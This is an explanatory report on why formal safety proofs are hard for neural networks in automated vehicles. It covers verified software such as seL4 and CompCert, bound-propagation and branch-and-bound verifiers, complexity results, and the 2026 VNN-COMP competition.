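# Why formal safety proofs are unlikely for complex deep-learning systems such as trajectory predictors and end-to-end driving stacks

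## What is claimed, and what would a formal proof of safety be?

Automated vehicles rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some of these networks recognise objects, and some forecast where other road users will go. In newer designs, a single large network turns camera images into a planned path. A mistake can kill someone, so engineers and regulators want strong evidence of safety before these vehicles drive in public. The strongest evidence engineering can offer is a formal proof of safety, a mathematical demonstration that a system satisfies a stated safety property for every input in a stated set. Such proofs exist for some conventional software, but it is much less clear that anyone can produce them for the networks in a car.

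A blunt statement of the doubt comes from Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey that four engineers at the universities of Erlangen-Nuremberg and Ulm published in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* in November 2024. Most of the survey deals with standards and regulation. The argument about proof takes up only a few paragraphs, but it contains four separate statements, and they differ a good deal in strength:

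- For complex architectures, formal proofs of AI safety "cannot be expected at this stage". Designers keep combining more and larger components, and behaviour depends on data. Training data fix the network's numbers, and the data that arrive on the road then affect what the network does with them.
- Fine-tuning, which means training a ready-made network further for a particular task, changes those numbers and makes earlier proofs about the network obsolete. Engineers therefore cannot prove the general-purpose parts safe once and carry the proofs over.
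- A formal approach that accounts for the dependence on data "might be theoretically possible".
- A general, closed-form solution (roughly, one formula or theorem that yields safety without a fresh computation for each system) "appears contradictory", given that engineers use these systems to map highly complex relationships.

The charge of contradiction is conceptual, so if it is right, faster computers will not change that. "At this stage" is a forecast about methods and machines, which a better tool could overturn. The point about fine-tuning concerns reuse, and fine-tuning makes proof more laborious but not impossible. Ullrich and colleagues offer no theorem or failed proof attempt in support, but they cite an earlier literature review, from which they conclude that safety research so far covers mainly simple AI systems. Their judgement dates from 2024, and both driving models and verification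 tools have changed since. The passage also does not define "formal proof", so any assessment of the claim depends on the definition used.

### What the networks compute

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products along with a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function from inputs to outputs.

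Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives two tiny examples that are worth keeping in mind. Both networks take two numbers, feed them through three ReLU units and combine the results. In one of them every weight is 1, 0 or −1, and the network computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the whole expression equals max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. This argument proves the result for every pair of numbers. The other network has the same shape but untidy weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, as trained networks often do. Bollig remarks that it is less clear what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it appears to approximate the maximum.

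Networks for driving differ from these in size and in how the layers connect. A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image or map, which suits it to local patterns. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. A transformer uses attention, which means it computes from the input itself how much each element should count when it processes each of the others. Ullrich and colleagues are partly referring to this when they write that behaviour depends on data at runtime.

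A trajectory predictor is a model that forecasts the paths of nearby road users from their recent motion and the scene. Early ones were Kalman filters, which assume something like constant speed and give a single path per vehicle. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from these filters to convolutional and recurrent networks and then to transformers. It tests DeMo++, a transformer-based predictor near the top of a public leaderboard. DeMo++ takes the lane layout and 5 seconds of history (position, speed and heading, ten times a second) for the target and the objects around it. It outputs six candidate paths for the next 6 seconds, each with a confidence score. One set of attention modules handles the influence of road users on each other, and another handles the influence of the lanes. Other designs may combine a convolutional network for a bird's-eye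 map with a recurrent network or transformer for the motion histories. Some researchers use one transformer, or even a large language model, for the whole task.

An end-to-end driving stack is a learned system, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. Early versions, such as PilotNet, mapped camera images directly to steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) stresses that modern stacks have internal structure. UniAD, for instance, contains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all of which its designers organised around the final plan. A trajectory predictor may therefore be part of an end-to-end stack, and a proof about the stack would have to cover it.

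The newest systems add language. NVIDIA's Alpamayo takes images from several cameras, the car's own recent motion and a text prompt. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it first generates reasoning text that links a driving decision to its causes. A separate decoder then starts from random noise and refines it into acceleration and curvature values, which the software converts into a path. The version that *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines has about 11.08 billion parameters (weights and constants) across a 27-layer image encoder, a 36-layer language model and a 36-layer decoder. The decoder runs ten times to produce 64 points along the path. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports that later versions were trained on 80,000 hours of driving (Alpamayo 1.5) and roughly 115,000 hours (Alpamayo 2).

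### Testing and proving

Testing runs a system on chosen inputs and records what happens. Gerwin Klein and colleagues show how little that can establish in *seL4*, their 2009 account of a verified operating-system kernel. Take this fragment of C, in which all three variables are integers:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

Two tests, x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16, together execute every line and every branch, and both pass. But the program divides by zero when x = 0, y = −1 or when x = −1, y = 0. Any competent tester would find those inputs if the program were one line long, but nobody can be sure of finding all such inputs in a large program.

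Bollig's network with the untidy weights has the same problem. On the three inputs above, its output lies within a quarter of the larger number. Proving something about its accuracy requires a specification, which is a set of inputs and a property the outputs must have on all of them. One possible specification is that for all x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 10, the output differs from the larger input by at most 0.5. This is false, because for (10, 0) the network returns 10.853. With a tolerance of 1, the statement is true. The proof is short because the three ReLU units can be on or off in only three combinations inside that square. Each combination reduces the network to a linear formula, and the largest error any of these formulas allows is 0.853. Without limits on the inputs, the statement is false again, because for (−10, −10) all three units output 0 and the network returns 0.07.

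So a proof is only as good as its specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) represents a specification as a pair (Φ, Ψ) of an input condition and an output condition. A network N satisfies the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that meets Φ. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a given network satisfies a specification or to find an input that violates it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that, in practice, verifiers search for a counterexample. If the search establishes that none exists, the property holds.

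The most studied property is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same label to every image within a small distance ε of one it labels correctly. A driving version might require the steering command to stay within a safe range for every fog density from none to thick at one spot on a road. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a disturbance like this varies continuously and so has uncountably many settings, while any test campaign can try only finitely many. More testing reduces the gaps between tested settings but cannot eliminate them.

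*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification methods from a safety perspective. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so people also want completeness, even though it takes more computing time. Unsoundness is worse than incompleteness, because a property that an unsound verifier reports as proved may be false.

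Soundness is also hard to check from a verifier's results alone. If no verifier can find a counterexample to a difficult property, nobody knows whether those that reported "proved" were right. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* summarises the 2026 edition of the field's annual contest, which includes a benchmark for this problem named SoundnessBench. Some of its problems contain deliberately planted counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding, so a verifier that reports "proved" on one of them must have a bug.

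### What a successful proof looks like

Klein and colleagues verified the seL4 kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The team proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves as a high-level specification prescribes. An abstract specification describes what the kernel does, a more detailed one describes how, and the C code implements it. For each neighbouring pair of these layers, they proved that every step the lower layer can take matches a step the upper layer allows. Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people build proofs, mechanically checked every step of the proof.

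Much of the work went into proving about 80 invariants, which are facts that must hold at all times, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The whole proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to this kernel. The stage that connected the detailed specification to the C code uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16.

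The result still rests on assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the binary code for some configurations, and the remaining assumptions the project now lists concern assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware and direct memory access. The seL4 project reports that users and testers have found no functional defect in the verified code since 2009, though they have found defects in the unverified code around it, including the boot code. The project's archived page, Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

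Changing the code can also require a lot of work on the proof. One optimisation touched less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, and the developers accept no code change without revalidating them. Ullrich and colleagues are right that altering a system can invalidate its proof, but this also happens with conventional software. With seL4, at least, people could see which parts of the proof a change had broken and keep the rest.

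CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions, and its correctness theorem covers an infinite set of inputs. For every source program, if CompCert produces code without reporting an error, that code behaves as the source program allows. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports that the early version took 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and about three person-years, with 76% of the lines devoted to the correctness proof. A group that tested compilers with randomly generated programs spent about six CPU-years on CompCert and found none of the optimisation-stage bugs it had found in every other compiler it tested.

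The proof can cover infinitely many programs because programs have a grammar. To show that the compiler translates `a + b` correctly, one assumes that it translates `a` and `b` correctly and then reasons only about the plus sign. The same method covers expressions of any size. The step that assigns variables to processor registers was hard to prove correct directly, so Leroy used an unverified heuristic with a small verified checker that inspects each result and aborts the compilation if something is wrong. According to the CompCert manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified. One reason the rest are not is that stages such as preprocessing have no mathematical specification, so there is no correctness theorem to state about them.

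Both proofs, as Ghalan and colleagues note, target explicit rule-based logic. This makes it easier to identify what must be proved. In the C fragment above, a reader can see the danger at the division sign, and the condition for safety is that the divisor isn't zero. The designers of seL4 intended its invariants and could name them. A trained network lacks such clues because nobody chose any individual weight for a reason.

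Alpamayo's inference code, which *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examines, is 3,462 lines of Python, well under half the length of seL4's C code. If a team verified all of it the way seL4 was verified, they would show that the program multiplies and adds as the architecture prescribes. They would still not know whether the resulting path avoids a cyclist, because that depends on the model's 11 billion parameters.

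A formal proof also needs a specification. seL4's developers could write one because they had decided what the kernel should do. Bollig observes that specifying an image classifier would require writing down when a picture shows a dog, and anyone able to do that would probably not need the network. A full specification of safe driving from camera images would have to define, in terms of pixels, which images contain a pedestrian. People can write down narrower properties, such as a limit on how far the steering may move when an image changes slightly, and verifiers for neural networks work on properties of that kind.

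## How does a program prove something about a neural network, and why does the cost grow?

Because a specification usually covers infinitely many inputs, a verifier has to deal with the whole set at once. Most verifiers do this by bound propagation, which means pushing the set through the network layer by layer to get limits that the output cannot exceed. If those limits satisfy the specification, the proof is finished. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how this works and where it goes wrong:

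f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1.

Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The largest value of f is 2, for example at (1, 0). Suppose the specification is that f never exceeds 2.5. This is true, and a verifier has to prove it from the weights.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Since x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], y₁ and y₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each of these ranges into [0, 2], and adding them gives [0, 4]. It is true that f never exceeds 4, but this limit is too high to settle whether f can exceed 2.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

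The slack arises because y₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), while y₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1). The intervals don't record that both units share the same inputs, so the method adds two maxima that cannot occur together.

Depth makes this much worse. Take a layer that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b) and apply it repeatedly. Two such layers double both inputs, so the true range after two layers is [−2, 2], but intervals give [−4, 4]. After 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Something similar happens in trained networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports an experiment that used intervals instead of a tighter method for some of the units in networks that recognise handwritten digits. This moved the output limits by up to 5.64 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six. The limits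 were still sound, but too loose to prove much.

### Straight lines

An algorithm named CROWN keeps the connection to the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, one above the curve and one below. If a unit's input y can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1. This is exact at both ends and too high by 1 in the middle, at y = 0. Putting it into f gives

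f ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and repeats the substitution one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. Where a weight is negative, an upper limit on the output uses the lower line instead of the upper one.

The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, because all such lines stay below ReLU. With slope 1, the lower limit on f is 2x₁ ≥ −2. With slope 0, it is 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes with the kind of gradient method also used to train networks. Changing the slope of the lower line doesn't improve the upper limit in the example, since no straight line that stays above ReLU on [−2, 2] is lower than y/2 + 1 at any point. So CROWN could prove that f never exceeds 3.5, but it couldn't determine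 whether f ever exceeds 2.5.

### Splitting into cases

The lines introduce an error only where a unit's input could have either sign. Such a unit is undecided. Once the sign is fixed, ReLU is exactly y or exactly 0. Branch and bound makes use of this. When the limits are too loose, the verifier picks an undecided unit, splits the input set into the part where that unit's input is negative and the part where it is positive, and computes new limits for each. For f ≤ 2.5 the search could go as follows:

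- Where y₁ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0, so f ≤ y₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This part is finished.
- Where y₁ ≥ 0, the limit is y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at (1, 1). The verifier has to split again.
  - If also y₂ ≤ 0, then f = y₁ ≤ 2.
  - If also y₂ ≥ 0, then f = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Three cases cover the whole square, and the limit is now 2, the true maximum. If the specification had been f ≤ 1.9, the search would have found a counterexample such as (1, 0). Each split settles one of finitely many units, so with exact arithmetic the procedure always ends. This makes it complete, whereas intervals and CROWN by themselves are sound but incomplete.

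Verification takes longer as the number of cases grows, and each undecided unit can double that number, so n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. It's easy to build a network where the number does grow exponentially. One such network consists of 20 copies of the example side by side, each with its own two inputs, with their outputs added together. The true maximum of the sum is 40, and the specification is that it never exceeds 40.5. The verifier's upper limit for each copy is 3 until it has split that copy far enough, and 2 after that. Even one copy at 3 brings the total to at least 41, so the verifier can't finish a case until all 20 copies are at 2. Each copy needs three cases, so the whole network needs 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, although it has only 40 ReLU units. A person would see that the copies are independent and treat them separately, but the units of a trained network share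 their inputs, so this shortcut is rarely available.

The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the margin and the size of the input set, as well as the number of units. If the specification allowed the sum to reach 60, CROWN would prove it without any splitting. If the original example covered only x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, y₁ and y₂ would always be at least 0.1, no unit would be undecided, and f would be 2x₁. Verifiers therefore do best on small neighbourhoods around a single input, and much worse on sets as large as "every scene this car might meet".

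Newer verifiers get through the cases faster. β-CROWN builds the assumed signs into the calculation of the limits, so it need not solve a separate optimisation problem for each case, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once if memory allows. NeuralSAT records combinations of signs that it finds to be impossible and skips every later case that contains one. Neither technique removes the exponential worst case.

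### Why attention is harder to bound

The layers so far multiply their inputs by fixed weights, but attention, which trajectory predictors such as DeMo++ rely on, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. To score how much one vehicle matters for another, the network computes a list of numbers from each, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, the network multiplies each weight by other numbers computed from the corresponding vehicle and adds up the products.

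Products are hard to bound tightly. Let x and y both lie in [−1, 1]. If y equals x, the product is x², which lies in [0, 1], but interval bounds give [−1, 1]. Linear bounds do not improve the lower limit. The tightest ones from below over this square are x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1, and both equal −1 at x = y = 0. Splitting the range at x = 0 raises the lower limit to 0, because x and y then have the same sign in each half.

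Splitting generally works less well for products than for ReLU, though. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a split at the kink leaves no error. But x² is curved everywhere. Over an interval of width w, the line joining the curve's two ends lies up to w²/4 above it, so halving the interval cuts the error to a quarter but never removes it. If a property holds with only a small margin, the verifier may have to split many times, and if it holds with no margin, the splitting may never end.

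Softmax also loosens the bounds. Suppose a network gives two vehicles the softmax weights a and 1 − a, with a between 0.2 and 0.8, then multiplies each weight by 10 and adds the results. The output is always 10, but interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent and gives a range from 4 to 16.

The library behind α,β-CROWN (a verifier that combines the methods above) can still compute sound limits for transformers automatically. But Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange noted in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) that the existing methods for verifying safety properties of transformers were all incomplete. The exponentials in softmax are part of the difficulty. For networks with smooth functions like these, exact verification leads to equations that may or may not be decidable (solvable in every case by some algorithm). Bournez, Cohen and Wurm point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks*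 (2026) that decidability here depends on contested hypotheses, so they study a version with a small tolerance around the property, which is decidable.

### Is the problem itself hard?

A cleverer method than branch and bound might avoid the exponential growth, so computer scientists have asked how hard the problem is for any algorithm. They usually compare it with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Trying all choices takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables. 3-SAT belongs to the class NP, which contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, one whose running time grows like some fixed power of the input size, would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers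 expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it, and this is the open question of P versus NP.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too, by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not x" is 1 − x, and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" is

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all m clauses. The output can reach m only if some assignment makes every clause true, so a verifier that decides whether the output can reach m has also solved the formula.

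A network's inputs are real numbers, so they can take values between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, the "or" unit returns 1, and the output reaches m even if the formula contradicts itself. The construction therefore needs extra units that force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in this part of the published proofs. They also filled a gap in the other half of the argument, which must show that every "yes" answer has a short proof. Their short proof lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once those states are fixed, only a linear program remains, which computers can solve quickly.

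*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a neater construction with four units per clause. Three of them compute ReLU(ℓ − ½) with weight ⅔, where ℓ is the value of one of the clause's three terms. The fourth computes ReLU(L − ⅓) with weight −1, where L is the average of the three values. If t of the terms are true and t is at least 1, the clause contributes t/3 − (t − 1)/3 = ⅓. If none is true, it contributes 0. Setting every input to ½ now gives −⅙ per clause, so it no longer helps. Soltanalian proves that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the network's maximum over all real inputs equals one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

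In these constructions, a "yes" means that a bad input exists, and that input is a short proof of the answer. Proving a network safe means proving the answer is "no". Nobody knows a way to write short proofs of "no" that works for every network, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A safety certificate may have to list something like the whole tree of cases.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer, a single output, and weights that take only three different values. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, no fast bounding method can guarantee that its limits are within, say, a factor of 100 of the truth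 on every network. The same paper also proves that it is NP-hard to compute the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change with the input. An engineer would want to know this rate in order to limit how far the steering moves when an image changes slightly.

A small number of inputs does not by itself make a deep network easy to verify. A specification that varies only the density of fog at one spot, for example, has a single number as its input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one real input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer. The proof encodes all the variables of a formula as the base-4 digits of a single number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Part of the network outputs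 zero only for numbers very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables, and the remaining layers read off the digits and check the clauses. The width stays at four, but the number of layers grows with the formula. The problem is easy with one unit per layer, and it is still open for widths two and three on this input range.

### Networks that run repeatedly, and transformers

A car does not run its network once. It drives in a closed loop, where the system's outputs change what its sensors see next. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies a simple version of this, in which a ReLU network with four units per layer takes four numbers and returns four new ones, which become its next input. The question is whether the numbers can ever enter some forbidden region. The difficulty depends on how many steps the question covers:

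- If the number of steps is no larger than the description of the problem, the question is NP-complete.
- If the description gives the number of steps in ordinary binary notation, so that it can be exponentially large, the question is complete for NEXPTIME, a class like NP except that checking a proof may take exponential time.
- With no limit on the steps it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in all cases.

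The proof constructs networks that simulate an arbitrary computer program and store the program's memory in the digits of the four numbers, which requires unlimited precision. A vehicle's computer has a fixed amount of memory, so strict undecidability does not apply to it. Nor does it apply to a specification that covers a limited time, such as the next ten seconds. For driving, the more relevant finding is that the problem gets harder as the number of steps grows.

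Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange ask whether any input makes a given transformer encoder produce a particular output. An encoder reads a sequence of any length and returns one result. They find the question undecidable for an idealised class of encoders that compute without rounding and put all their attention on the highest-scoring elements. It remains undecidable when the precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. It becomes decidable if the numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do on real hardware. But for one class of these fixed-precision encoders it is NEXPTIME-hard, so no fast algorithm can solve every case. This conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, because some problems in NEXPTIME are known to have no fast algorithm.

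The undecidability depends on inputs of unlimited length. A predictor that reads five seconds of motion for a limited number of vehicles has inputs of limited length, and for these the question is decidable for every kind of encoder that a computer can run. It is still at least NP-hard in general for classes that include the idealised encoders. The paper excludes transformers that combine an encoder with a decoder, which produces its output piece by piece, because earlier work had shown that these transformers can carry out any computation, so nearly every such question about them is undecidable. A driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path could raise the same problem, unless its designers limit how much it may write.

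### What the worst case implies for one network

NP-completeness describes the difficulty of verification across all networks and specifications. If P and NP differ, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all of them. A verifier might still find the yes-or-no answer for one particular network and specification in a second, so NP-completeness does not show that a proof about a given trajectory predictor is infeasible.

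Tests on small networks support this. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible on–off patterns. One property was that the network advises "strong right" when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The verifier proved it in about 5.4 hours with 58,914 splits, never nested more than 46 deep. Often, after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the limits determined whether each remaining unit was on or off. But it ran out of time on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The complexity results could not have predicted which of the two proofs would succeed.

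The networks in the hardness proofs have weights chosen to encode a formula, and training would hardly produce those exact values. Soltanalian tests whether the hardness depends on such precise weights by adding random noise to every one. For noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1, no complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. Verification stays hard because the gap between a formula that some assignment satisfies and one that is far from satisfiable grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and noise this small cannot close it. Soltanalian notes that this does not show typical trained networks to be hard, since an adversary still picks the network before the noise is added. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads to easy networks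 or hard ones.

The complexity results give limited support to the claim by Ullrich and colleagues that formal proofs "cannot be expected". They explain why nobody should expect a tool that reliably handles whatever network a carmaker trains, but they don't rule out proofs about networks that happen to be easy to verify or that engineers have designed to be easy. Sälzer and Lange's argument suggests one way to design such networks, since the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm whenever the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

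### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow a complete verifier has to be. Running times of 2ⁿ and 2 to the power √n both grow faster than any polynomial, but for n = 400 the second is about a million steps, while the first is more than 10¹²⁰, far too many to run. To put more precise limits on running time, researchers have assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2 to the power cn steps.

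The hypothesis is false. OpenAI released a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic independently released another the same month. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. 3-SAT and ReLU network verification are still NP-complete, because their NP-completeness proofs don't depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open.

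Some of the finer results on verification did rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it is a plain linear formula. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions is at most on the order of n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. A verifier can check them one by one. For ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers of 50 units, this bound is roughly 10⁵¹ regions, which is far fewer than 10⁹⁰ but still far too many to check. Froese and colleagues showed that, if the hypothesis holds and the number of layers is fixed, no algorithm can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than in proportion to d. They concluded that going through the regions is "essentially optimal", and a revision of their paper from September 2026 still states this. Eight weeks after that revision, the hypothesis could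 no longer be assumed. The conclusion might well be true, since nobody has published a verification algorithm that beats this approach, but at present it has no proof.

A weaker result in the same paper survives because it rests on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption concerns Clique, the problem of deciding whether a network of points contains k points that are all connected to each other. The assumption is that no algorithm solves Clique in a time where k affects only a separate factor and the power of the input size stays fixed. If this is true, the exponent in verification time must grow with the number of inputs, d. It might grow like √d instead of d, which would make a large difference in practice. The new algorithms do not refute FPT ≠ W[1], but they remove one argument for it, which was that it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

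There are two proposals for recovering more. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* describes one, Stefan Szeider's suggestion to assume directly that a version of Clique on a k × k grid is as hard as people had thought. This would again rule out algorithms for Clique whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Froese and colleagues derived their bound from a coloured version of Clique, with a number of inputs proportional to k, so their bound should hold again too. It would then depend on a newer assumption that fewer people have tried to disprove.

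Brunner and colleagues prefer the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out running times such as 2 to the power n^0.99 for satisfiability, where n is the length of the formula, but permits the small speedups of the new algorithms. They prove a general rule for carrying such limits over from 3-SAT to other problems. Soltanalian's construction fits the rule because it needs only four ReLU units per clause. Together, the rule and the construction imply that, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no complete verifier can handle every ReLU network of size n in 2 to the power n^0.99 steps. The hypothesis it replaces would have given a slightly stronger limit, but the difference hardly matters to anyone planning to verify a large network.

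The new algorithms will not speed up verification either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every assignment for any formula that would fit in a computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin found that the improved method would overtake the best existing methods only at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, which is more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

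Even a practical, faster 3-SAT algorithm would speed up another problem only if the translation into 3-SAT kept the formula small. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples from graph theory where the natural translation of a problem of size n needs about n log n variables, and the extra logarithm cancels the gain. Translating a neural network is likely to be worse, because the formula has to represent every multiplication and addition bit by bit and so grows with the number of weights. Branch and bound only has to split on the undecided units. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights but at most 1,000 undecided units.

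## How large a network can be verified today?

Whether training produces networks that are easy or hard to verify is an empirical question, and the largest public experiment is VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 benchmarks. In July 2026 there were 13 tools, from 11 teams, and 30 benchmarks.

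### The 2026 competition

Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, which enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose a machine with one 24 GB graphics processor (GPU). Time limits are short, with 116 seconds for an instance about the aircraft system ACAS Xu and six hours in total for the 18 instances for the largest network.

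A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The total therefore shows how well a tool did relative to the other tools, not how much it solved. On one benchmark, the best tool scored 100 with 22 of 60 instances unsettled.

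α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 instances of the regular track, or 94%: 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637.

The 94% would not hold for networks that engineers built without verifiers in mind. One benchmark comes from a database system in which one network chooses which of several others to run. Verifiers could not handle this choice, so the designers trained a single larger network instead. Other designers shrank their models. However, some benchmarks leave out every instance that a simple method can prove, which makes the remaining instances harder than average.

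### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. Agate gave 955, mostly or entirely because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. An invalid counterexample does less harm than a false proof because anyone can expose it by running the network on that input.

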